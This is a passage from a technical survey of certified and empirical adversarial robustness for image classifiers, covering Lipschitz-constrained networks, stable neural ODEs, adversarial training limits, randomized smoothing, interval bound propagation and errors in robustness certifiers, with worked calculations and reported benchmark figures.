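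In the second row, the ordinary network still reached 91% without the faint directions, 3 points less than with all directions, and the constrained network hardly changed. Directions 17 to 512 evidently carry most of the same information at a size that a robust classifier can at least partly use. The faint features therefore make ordinary learning easier, but losing them accounts for only a few points of the gap between 94% and the roughly 77% that 1-Lipschitz networks of this kind reach. The rest must come from how the two networks use the stronger directions. On those directions, the 1-Lipschitz network trained on all 50,000 images certified 89% of the training images and 61% of the test images.

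## Networks built from stable differential equations

CPL, one of the residual layers compared above, comes from a differential equation. A residual layer takes an input x and returns x + h·f(x). The Euler method, the simplest way to solve the equation dx/dt = f(x) numerically, applies this update repeatedly with a small step size h, evaluating f at each new point. A residual network resembles a solver that takes one step per layer, with a new f each time. With f(x) = −x and a start at 1, ten steps of size 0.1 give 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, while the exact solution at time 1 is 0.368. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) uses the differential equation itself as the model. Training fits f, and a numerical solver computes the output at some time T.

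Designers can then use the theory of when two solutions of a differential equation move apart. An ordinary residual network offers little control over how much distances grow. Even if the correction each layer adds has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.1, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 1.1, and 50 layers can stretch them by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

### Three kinds of stability

Dynamics are non-expansive if the distance between any two solutions never grows, and contractive if it shrinks at least exponentially. An equilibrium, a point at which f is zero, is Lyapunov stable if solutions that start close enough to it stay close to it. If they also converge to it, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and its region of attraction is the set of starting points from which solutions converge to it.

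Equations of the form dx/dt = Ax in the plane give an example of each kind of stability. If A has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), all points rotate about the origin and distances stay the same, so the dynamics are non-expansive. If A = −I, every distance is multiplied by e^(−t) after time t, so the dynamics are contractive. If A has the rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), every solution tends to the origin, which is therefore asymptotically stable, but a perturbation can grow before it dies out. The worst-case growth factor is 1.56 at time 1 and falls to 0.14 by time 5. Replacing the 4 with 400 leaves the origin asymptotically stable but raises the factor at time 1 to about 147.

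Non-expansive and contractive dynamics give a numerical certificate because they bound the block's Lipschitz constant by 1 or less. Multiplying this bound by those of the other layers bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Lyapunov stability alone gives no numerical certificate, because it guarantees only that some safe distance exists, which may be extremely small.

### How large a step may be

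A non-expansive equation does not guarantee a non-expansive network, because an Euler step can overshoot. For dx/dt = −x, steps of size 2.5 take 1 to −1.5 and then to 2.25, although the true solution shrinks towards zero. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, show how to avoid this for the equation dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), whose solutions run downhill on a convex surface and so never move apart. The activation function σ must never decrease and must have a slope of at most 1. The Euler step is

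x − hAᵀσ(Ax + b).

To see when this step is non-expansive, take two inputs x and y and write u = Ax + b, v = Ay + b and s = σ(u) − σ(v). No entry of s is larger in size than the matching entry of u − v, and their signs never conflict, so ⟨u − v, s⟩ ≥ ‖s‖². The squared distance after the step is therefore

‖x − y − hAᵀs‖² = ‖x − y‖² − 2h⟨u − v, s⟩ + h²‖Aᵀs‖²
≤ ‖x − y‖² − h(2 − h‖A‖²)‖s‖².

A step cannot increase the distance between two inputs as long as h ≤ 2/‖A‖². For one-dimensional inputs with A = 2, b = 0 and ReLU, the limit on h is 0.5, and the step multiplies positive inputs by 1 − 4h. At h = 0.5, it sends 1 and 3 to −1 and −3, which are still 2 apart. At h = 0.6, it sends them to −1.4 and −4.2, which are 2.8 apart.

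When training makes the weight matrix A too large for the step size h, Sherry and colleagues keep A unchanged and split the step into smaller ones. For example, if ‖A‖ = 3 and h = 1, the largest allowed step is 2/‖A‖² = 2/9, or about 0.22, so the network takes five steps of 0.2 with the same weights. The network therefore becomes deeper during training without gaining parameters.

### The growth bound

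For a general f, the logarithmic norm measures how fast two solutions can separate. Let J be the matrix of slopes of f at some point. Its logarithmic norm μ is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 and, unlike an ordinary norm, it can be negative. If μ is the largest such value over all points, then ⟨x − y, f(x) − f(y)⟩ ≤ μ‖x − y‖². The left-hand side is half the rate at which the squared distance changes, so

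‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(μt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

In the examples above, μ is 0 for the rotation and −1 for A = −I. For the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), averaging with the transpose gives the rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1), whose eigenvalues are 1 and −3. So μ = 1, and the bound at time 1 is e ≈ 2.72, while the true growth is 1.56.

An activation function complicates the calculation because, in dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), the slopes of σ multiply the rows of A. If these slopes range from 0.1 to 1, the rotation's matrix can become one with rows (0, 1) and (−0.1, 0), for which μ is 0.45. One therefore has to take the largest μ over all possible combinations of slopes.

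The bound also applies to the exact solution, and the solver's output can violate it. Ten Euler steps of size 0.1 applied to the rotation stretch distances by 5%, although μ = 0. A certificate therefore has to account for the steps the network computes.

### Image classifiers and denoisers with non-expansive steps

Making every layer non-expansive is stricter than necessary, because a contractive layer can make up for an expansive one. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, alternate the two kinds. Their activation function has slopes of 0.5 and 1, and their weight matrices are meant to be orthogonal. They allow a contractive step of size h₁ and an expansive step of size h₂ if

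(1 + h₂)·√(1 − h₁ + h₁²) ≤ 1.

At h₁ = 0.5, h₂ may be at most 0.15, a stricter limit than necessary. The slopes of the contractive step lie between 1 − h₁ and 1 − h₁/2, so at h₁ = 0.5 the step shrinks every distance to at most 0.75 of its size, and h₂ could be as large as 0.33.

On a toy problem with points in a plane, networks with only contractive layers had a median accuracy of 97.3%, and networks with both kinds of layer had 98%. The total integration time, which Celledoni and colleagues use to measure complexity, fell from 19.8 to 1.8. On CIFAR-10, the mixed architecture came close to 90% clean accuracy without weight constraints. With constraints, it resisted a ten-step attack on 1,024 test images better than an ordinary residual network with about twice as many parameters, at all three margin targets they tried. They plot these accuracies but don't tabulate them, so the exact loss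 of clean accuracy is hard to state. They also enforced orthogonality only through a penalty, so the Lipschitz bound is approximate.

Sherry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier built only from non-expansive steps. They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the loss and shrinks the perturbation back to size ε whenever it exceeds that limit. The table shows accuracy under 100 PGD steps, averaged over a range of ℓ2 perturbation sizes.

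| Network | Clean accuracy | Average attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network | 90.2% | 14.2% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 90.1% | 30.4% |
| Non-expansive network | 84.2% | 23.4% |

The constraint lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. Adversarial training lowered it by almost nothing and gave more robustness against this attack, but it gave no proof of robustness. Sherry and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 7-point difference in attacked accuracy to a 6.9-point difference in clean accuracy, but the clean accuracies they report differ by only 5.9 points. They suggest that the ordinary network is more accurate because it is more expressive. It also has about twice as many parameters.

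The training loss may have limited the constrained network's robustness. It was a hinge loss with a target margin of 0.1, which Sherry and colleagues chose because it suited the ordinary network. Even if the whole classifier were 1-Lipschitz, a margin of 0.1 would certify a radius of only 0.07, half the smallest radius in common use. Sherry and colleagues report no CRA. The CPL networks in the earlier comparison use the same kind of step with losses that encourage larger margins, and their CRA at 36/255 was above 60%.

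The same steps barely reduce performance in denoising. Sherry and colleagues added strong noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15, to photographs from the BSDS500 dataset and trained a non-expansive network to remove it. The network performed about as well as DnCNN, a standard unconstrained denoiser with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing Euler's method with more accurate solvers gave no improvement.

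A likely reason is that denoising seldom requires a network to increase the distance between inputs. Independent noise usually moves two photographs further apart, so the clean outputs are closer together than the noisy inputs. In the regression bound, K is then at most about 1 for most pairs, so setting L = 1 reduces accuracy only slightly.

The constraint also has a benefit for reconstruction methods that apply a denoiser many times in a row. If the denoiser leaves at least one image unchanged, keeping h strictly below 2/‖A‖² ensures that the sequence of outputs converges. Non-expansiveness alone doesn't ensure this, since a rotation, for example, is non-expansive but can keep moving a point in a circle. When Sherry and colleagues applied each denoiser repeatedly to one image, theirs converged and DnCNN diverged.

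### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, gave evidence that their network resisted PGD because its gradients pointed the wrong way, rather than because the network was robust. They replaced the first layer of a small residual network with a stabilised neural ODE and trained the network without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it had a clean accuracy of 91.57% and an accuracy of 62.35% under a 20-step PGD attack with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.031 (about 8/255). A comparable network trained with TRADES had a clean accuracy of 76.29% and an accuracy of 45.24% under attack.

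They then put the same block into a larger network and changed the solver.

| Solver | Clean accuracy | After 20 attack steps | After 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, error tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Adaptive, error tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Fixed steps, Euler | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed steps, fourth order | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |

An adaptive solver chooses its step sizes by estimating its own error, so a small change to the image also changes the step sizes. Huang and colleagues argue that this disturbs the gradient enough to misdirect PGD. An ordinary neural ODE without the stabilised design behaved the same way. Its accuracy after 20 attack steps was 42.69% with the adaptive solver and 0% with fixed steps.

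Huang and colleagues trained a separate network with each solver, so the networks in the table also differ in their weights, and this comparison alone does not prove that the gradients were at fault. As further evidence, they report that adaptive solvers do not protect against SPSA, which uses no gradients, or CW, which uses a different objective from PGD.

They prove that the block is Lyapunov stable if it contains a small positive damping term, but they set that term to zero in most experiments. Even with damping, the theorem gives no radius to compare with 0.031.

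The classifiers of Celledoni and colleagues and of Sherry and colleagues avoid this particular problem because the number and size of their steps depend on the weights, not on the image. But neither paper describes a gradient-free attack on its classifiers.

### Changing a trained neural ODE as little as possible

De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, let perturbations grow somewhat to keep more accuracy. They first train a classifier that contains the neural ODE dx/dt = σ(Ax + b) with 64 features. They then compute the smallest change to A that lowers the largest logarithmic norm to a chosen value δ, freeze the new A and retrain the other layers. Since the integration time T is 1, a perturbation would grow inside the block by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, when δ is 0.5.

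The table compares this method with an ordinary neural ODE and with one that is non-expansive by design. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at the middle ℓ∞ perturbation size tested.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Stabilised | Non-expansive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 97.7% / 49.5% | 97.7% / 83.7% | 90.2% / 74.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.03 | 88.2% / 42.0% | 88.4% / 65.1% | 83.3% / 62.9% |
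| CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 74.6% / 50.7% | 76.2% / 60.3% | 75.2% / 57.6% |
| SVHN | 0.006 | 91.7% / 57.2% | 92.2% / 73.1% | 90.7% / 71.1% |

(FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing.)

The clean and attacked accuracies in a cell may come from different networks, because De Marinis and colleagues chose δ separately for clean images and for each perturbation size, taking the value with the highest validation accuracy each time. The stabilised method's apparent gain in robustness without losing clean accuracy may therefore not hold for any single network. A defender has to pick one δ without knowing the attack, and De Marinis and colleagues conclude from the validation runs that the choice involves a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

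The non-expansive network has no δ to adjust, so it shows more clearly how the constraint affects clean accuracy. It lost 7.5 points on MNIST and 4.9 on FashionMNIST, but only 1.0 on SVHN, and it gained 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The gain probably has more to do with a weak baseline than with the constraint, since 74.6% is low for an unconstrained CIFAR-10 network.

All the attacks took a single gradient step, which makes them much weaker than PGD. De Marinis and colleagues describe the network of Huang and colleagues as provably stable and robust without mentioning the misleading gradients. They report neither a test for such gradients nor certified radii. Their bound for the whole CIFAR-10 network is e^δ times the norms of three convolutional layers, and they leave those norms at the values ordinary training produced.

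They also call the trade-off inevitable, but the theorem of Gottschling and colleagues that they cite concerns image reconstruction, not classification.

### Lyapunov functions as classifiers

A Lyapunov function V proves that an equilibrium is stable, much as the height of a ball in a bowl shows where it will come to rest. V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it falls along every solution in the region of attraction. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, train one such function for each class. Their Zubov-Net extracts features from an image with a ResNet-18, passes them through a neural ODE and predicts the class with the smallest value of

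W = 1 − e^(−V).

Training adds two losses to the classification loss. A consistency loss makes W fall along solutions at a prescribed rate, and a separation loss keeps the boundary of each class's region away from the equilibria of the other classes. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier methods lost accuracy because their regions of attraction did not match the classes.

They report higher accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. The attacked accuracies in the table are averages over five attacks, each with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 and 16/255.

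| Dataset | Neural ODE, clean | Neural ODE, attacked | Zubov-Net, clean | Zubov-Net, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.11% | 66.14% | 97.36% | 74.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.45% | 40.76% | 91.29% | 57.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.81% | 17.90% | 71.54% | 22.78% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 52.15% | 10.41% | 53.65% | 13.91% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.16 points on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly elsewhere. The accuracies under attack are much less convincing, because the attacks were failing even on an ordinary ResNet-18 without a neural ODE. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, that network had 31.0% accuracy after a single gradient step but 52.0% after ten steps of PGD. PGD could have used every perturbation that the single-step attack found, so it must have missed many. Doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 also lowered accuracy under PGD by only half a point.

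Luo and colleagues tested Zubov-Net on CIFAR-10 with stronger attacks, all at 16/255. Its accuracy was 59.4% under PGD, but 24.9% under Square, which uses no gradients, and 23.1% under VNI, which transfers perturbations from other networks. When attacks without access to a network's gradients do more damage than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, reduced Zubov-Net's accuracy to 6.8%, slightly better than the 3.3% and 4.3% of two other stable neural ODEs. Three kinds of adversarial training kept between 12.3% and 25.1%, with about 3.5 points less clean accuracy. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES gave 25.8% under AutoAttack and 88.8% clean accuracy.

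They also tested Zubov-Net with fixed Euler steps, which lowered its average accuracy under noise and attacks only from 67.1% to 65.3%. Its results therefore do not depend on an adaptive solver, unlike those of Huang and colleagues. But this does not show that the robustness is real, since the same attacks also failed on a network with no solver.

Zubov-Net comes with a formula for a certified radius,

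(1 − W) / (L_φ · L_W),

where W is the correct class's value at the extracted features, and L_φ and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W. The feature extractor is an unconstrained ResNet-18, for which any provable L_φ is likely to be enormous.

A more basic problem is that the proof assumes a consistency loss of exactly zero, which is impossible with more than one class. The method assigns each class the region where W is below 1. Since V is finite, W is below 1 everywhere, so each class's region is the whole space. A consistency loss of zero would then require every solution to approach the equilibria of all the classes at once. Luo and colleagues leave the case of an approximately minimised loss to future work, so the formula does not yet certify anything.

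## What the guarantee costs beyond robustness itself

Adversarial training held up better than stable differential equations under strong attacks, and it also does better than Lipschitz constraints. Chiron and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which reached 86.99% clean accuracy and 61.88% under AutoAttack with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. Their constrained network with L = 32 had nearly the same clean accuracy, 86.73%, but only 41.93% accuracy under attack. The most robust constrained network, trained with LiST and an offset of 3, reached 53.04% under attack, but its clean accuracy was 10 points lower than that of the adversarially trained network.

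Ordinary training gave 92.95% clean accuracy. If AutoAttack is a fair guide, a ResNet-18 loses about 6 points to reach this much robustness, while the most robust constrained network loses 16 points and is still easier to attack. At least 10 of those 16 points were therefore not needed for robustness. They are only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to having a proof, because the constrained networks also differ in their layers and training schedule, and adversarial training prepares a network for attacks much like those in the test.

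Larger networks show a similar gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset and perturbation size | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean attacked accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
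| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy, and like the Lipschitz constraint, it does so more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. In the comparisons that use the exact architecture, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

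Lipschitz networks are best compared with the models in the first row. The best LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, slightly above that row's mean, and a CRA of 55.8% at a perturbation size of 108/255 (0.424). This CRA is about 20 points below the row's mean accuracy under attack, even though the attacks use a larger perturbation size of 0.5. LipNeXt may be less robust than these models, or it may be more robust than its certificates show.

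### How much robustness a certificate can miss

Certificates can greatly understate a network's robustness. In the sweep over L, the network with L = 128 had a certified robust accuracy of only 0.77% at radius 36/255, although 32.76% of the test images withstood AutoAttack at radius 0.5. If few of those images have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, the certified radii of nearly all of them are too small by a factor of more than 3.5.

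The certificates are much tighter for the network with L = 1, which had a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 55.89% and a clean accuracy of 63.14%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the CRA understates robust accuracy by at most 7.3 points at a radius of 36/255.

The difference probably comes from how much of the permitted slope each network uses. A network with L = 1 must use nearly all of it to produce any useful margin, whereas cross-entropy training does little to push a network with L = 128 beyond a small part of it.

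### What a better attack can do

A stronger attack might lower the 61.88% accuracy that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept under AutoAttack. The defence *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which needs no adversarial training, had almost the same score, although in a different norm. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a ranking rule.

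In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used already known techniques to attack the defense on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Accuracy was 88.9% without an attack and 61.8% under AutoAttack. A PGD attack with 500 steps lowered it to 54.0%. They then replaced the defense's ranking rule with a plain average, attacked that version and applied the resulting perturbations to the original defense, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

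Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack stays within ε. A bug in the first version of this evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the stated limit, which made the defence look weaker than it was.

Defences that process the image before classification have similar problems. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of defences that clean the image with a diffusion model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence for AI agents that read web pages. On 60 pages, accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attack accounted for it.

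Zhang and colleagues write that all empirical defences have ended up broken except those based on adversarial training. The 61.88% of Chiron and colleagues' network is still an upper bound, but that record makes it much more believable than the same figure would be for a new kind of defence.

### The predicted ceiling of adversarial training

How much further could adversarial training go with more computation? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They then fitted the formula

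loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, so that they could also predict the result for perfect ones. The remaining loss then corresponds to an attacked accuracy of about 90%.

The formula also shows how to divide a given amount of computation between a larger network and more images. A network trained this way on 500 million images reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. Reaching the ceiling of human-level robustness would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then in use. All the experiments together used a little over 10²² operations, so the estimate extrapolates by nearly eight orders of magnitude.

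To check whether people would do better, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. If we count the other 7,371 as correct, average human accuracy was 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had either blurred the original object beyond recognition or produced a recognisable object of another class. Excluding these raises the network's attacked accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

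The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but three colleagues are a small sample. They also misjudged some of the unperturbed images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

The earlier argument from class separation is based only on distances between images in the dataset, which does not include the attacked images. Those distances leave room for a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but it would have to label some of the invalid images as horses when people see something else. Part of the missing robustness at this perturbation size may therefore not be worth having.

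We can infer little from this about the usual ℓ2 certificates, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.74, about twelve times their radius of 36/255.

The record has risen only a little since then. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a trained network by suppressing small deviations of its internal features from their means. In a network with the same clean accuracy as Bartoldson and colleagues' best, this raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%. In July 2026 Bunzel still listed the resulting model as the most robust on the leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard entries in that comparison end in 2024, so a better model may exist.

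### Proofs from random noise

Randomized smoothing can produce a certificate for any classifier, without constraining its layers. It classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common class. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives the correct class. A small shift of x changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so p changes gradually even if the underlying classifier's output changes abruptly.

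To find how fast p can change, move x in some direction. Let Z be the component of the noise in that direction, divided by σ, so that Z is a standard normal variable. Let h be 1 for the copies that the classifier labels correctly and 0 for the others. Differentiating the normal density gives

slope of p = (average of h·Z) / σ.

For a given p, this average is largest if the correctly labelled copies are exactly those with the largest Z, which means all those with Z above −Φ⁻¹(p). The average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the density of a standard normal variable. Now take as the score

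s(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)).

By the chain rule, its slope is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which is at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore turns any classifier into one with a (1/σ)-Lipschitz score. The prediction is certain to stay correct while p is above one half, that is, while s is positive, so the certified radius is

σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The probability p itself has a slope of at most φ(0)/σ, about 0.4/σ. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) uses a bound of √(2/π)/σ, about 0.8/σ, which is valid but twice as large as necessary for a quantity between 0 and 1.

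The noise level σ corresponds to 1/L. The table shows the share of noisy copies that the network must classify correctly to obtain a certificate.

| σ | Share needed for a radius of 36/255 | Share needed for a radius of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71.4% | 99.997% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 84.1% |

More noise lowers the share needed but makes the copies harder to classify. At σ = 1, the standard deviation of the noise equals the full range of pixel values, 0 to 1. Clean accuracy also falls because the smoothed classifier adds the same noise to unperturbed images.

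Sampling also limits the certified radius, because nobody can compute p exactly and one must estimate it from a finite number of copies, with a small accepted risk of error. With 10,000 copies and an accepted risk of 0.1%, one can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/10,000), or 99.93%, even if the network assigns every copy the same class. The certified radius is then at most 3.2σ. At σ = 0.25 this is 0.8, so no image can have a certificate for a radius of 1. Reaching that radius would take about 218,000 copies, all assigned the same class.

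A Lipschitz certificate needs one evaluation of the network and carries no such risk. Mangal and colleagues note that papers on smoothing typically test only 1% of the ImageNet validation images because the method takes so much computing time.

Recent work has tried to loosen each of these limits. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies σ with the input, because no single σ does well at both small and large radii. On CIFAR-10 it chooses among 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The choice of σ needs its own guarantee so that an attacker can't change it. The method reportedly performs well across radii with modest extra computation.

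*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) deals with a variant that uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. At high noise levels, the diffusion model makes errors that the classifier has not learned to handle. Training the classifier to handle them raised certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

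*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times faster. It measures perturbations in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 it reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, the calculation treats the network as linear around each image, so without a bound on the error of that approximation, these figures are estimates rather than proofs.

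Bai and colleagues take a different approach to clean accuracy, averaging the class probabilities of an ordinary network, with weight 1 − α, and a robust network, with weight α. The ordinary network can shift the gap between two classes by at most 1 − α, so it cannot change the robust network's prediction when that network's margin is above (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.8 this threshold is 0.25.

Suppose each probability of the robust network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct class and 0.05 to the runner-up. The certified radius is 0.85/2 = 0.425 for the robust network alone and (0.85 − 0.25)/2 = 0.30 for the mixture. The ordinary network can correct mistakes only where the robust one is unsure, but the certified radii there were already small. Among the 98 ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison, a later hybrid of this kind has the highest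 clean accuracy, 95.2%.

### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation produces certificates in ℓ∞ without a global Lipschitz constant. It starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε for every pixel value and computes an interval for every unit of the network in turn. If a layer multiplies by W and adds b, intervals with centres c and half-widths r become intervals with

centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

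where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. ReLU simply replaces negative endpoints with zero. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation up to ε can change the prediction.

These intervals are often far too wide because they ignore how units depend on one another. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and a first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each result lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these results, the computed interval runs from −4 to 4, but the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

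One can train a network by computing the usual loss on these worst-case scores. Oddly, training with tighter bounds gives worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations: tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, and training with interval bounds produces networks for which those bounds are fairly tight. Lipschitz training had a similar effect on the product bound.

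Training on intervals alone restricts the network so much that clean accuracy drops sharply. Newer methods therefore mix in adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked images).

Another, SABR, computes intervals for a smaller box around an attacked image. Neither loss is an upper bound on the true worst case any more, so a separate program called a verifier has to supply the proof after training. A complete verifier splits the set of perturbations into ever smaller pieces until it has proved each piece safe or found a counterexample. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially. For the same reason, adversarially trained networks are generally too hard to certify after training.

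Melis and colleagues replace the loss on attacked images with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. When tested in the same set-up, their method reached certified accuracy up to 5.40 points higher than an earlier method that imitates the teacher's internal features. They also report the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks.

Such records deserve some caution. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out that papers usually report one setting per method, although each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched for each method's best settings along the whole trade-off, with the same search budget for all. Many methods did better on both measures than their published results, which suggests that earlier teams had not tuned them well. In this comparison,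 recent progress was much smaller than reported, especially for larger perturbations. SABR was generally better at settings with high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP at settings with high certified accuracy.

Poor tuning therefore caused part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from these proofs, as it did for Lipschitz networks with the default temperature. Kaulen and colleagues still describe networks trained for certification as far less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones.

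### When certificates are wrong

All these comparisons depend on the certificates being correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) identify three flaws in a published program that certifies Lipschitz networks.

The most dramatic error involved small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network computes the same scores as before. But the program calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too small and reported a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

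The program also certified any input whose output scores were all equal as robust at every radius, although such an input lies on a decision boundary, where the true radius is zero. Gradient descent was enough to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The third flaw was that rounding reduced the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights to exactly 0.

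An attacker has to tamper with the weights or search for special inputs to exploit these flaws, so the flaws are no reason to distrust the CRA figures that researchers report for their own networks. They matter to anyone who downloads a network from a stranger who claims it is robust. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions, bounds each layer's norm from above instead of approaching it from below, and has a machine-checked proof of its code.

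Even that program can issue false certificates, because its proof assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas real networks round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for certified inputs whose prediction changed within the certified radius when the network ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The search found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, it found none among the test images.

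An attacker who controls the weights can cause the program to issue false certificates. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, and the rounding errors remain after the subtraction. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar tampering produced 204 false certificates on FashionMNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued.

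A larger L does not help, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. Murray bounds the rounding error separately, for every input within the radius, and requires the margin to cover that too. This takes milliseconds per image and lowered CRA only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the drop was larger but measuring the network's rounding errors in advance recovered most of it.

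The networks in these tests were small and fully connected. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, about a sixteenth of 36/255. Rounding errors can accumulate over many layers, so the margin for error may be smaller in the largest constrained networks, some of which train with low-precision numbers.

### Whether a proof is worth its price

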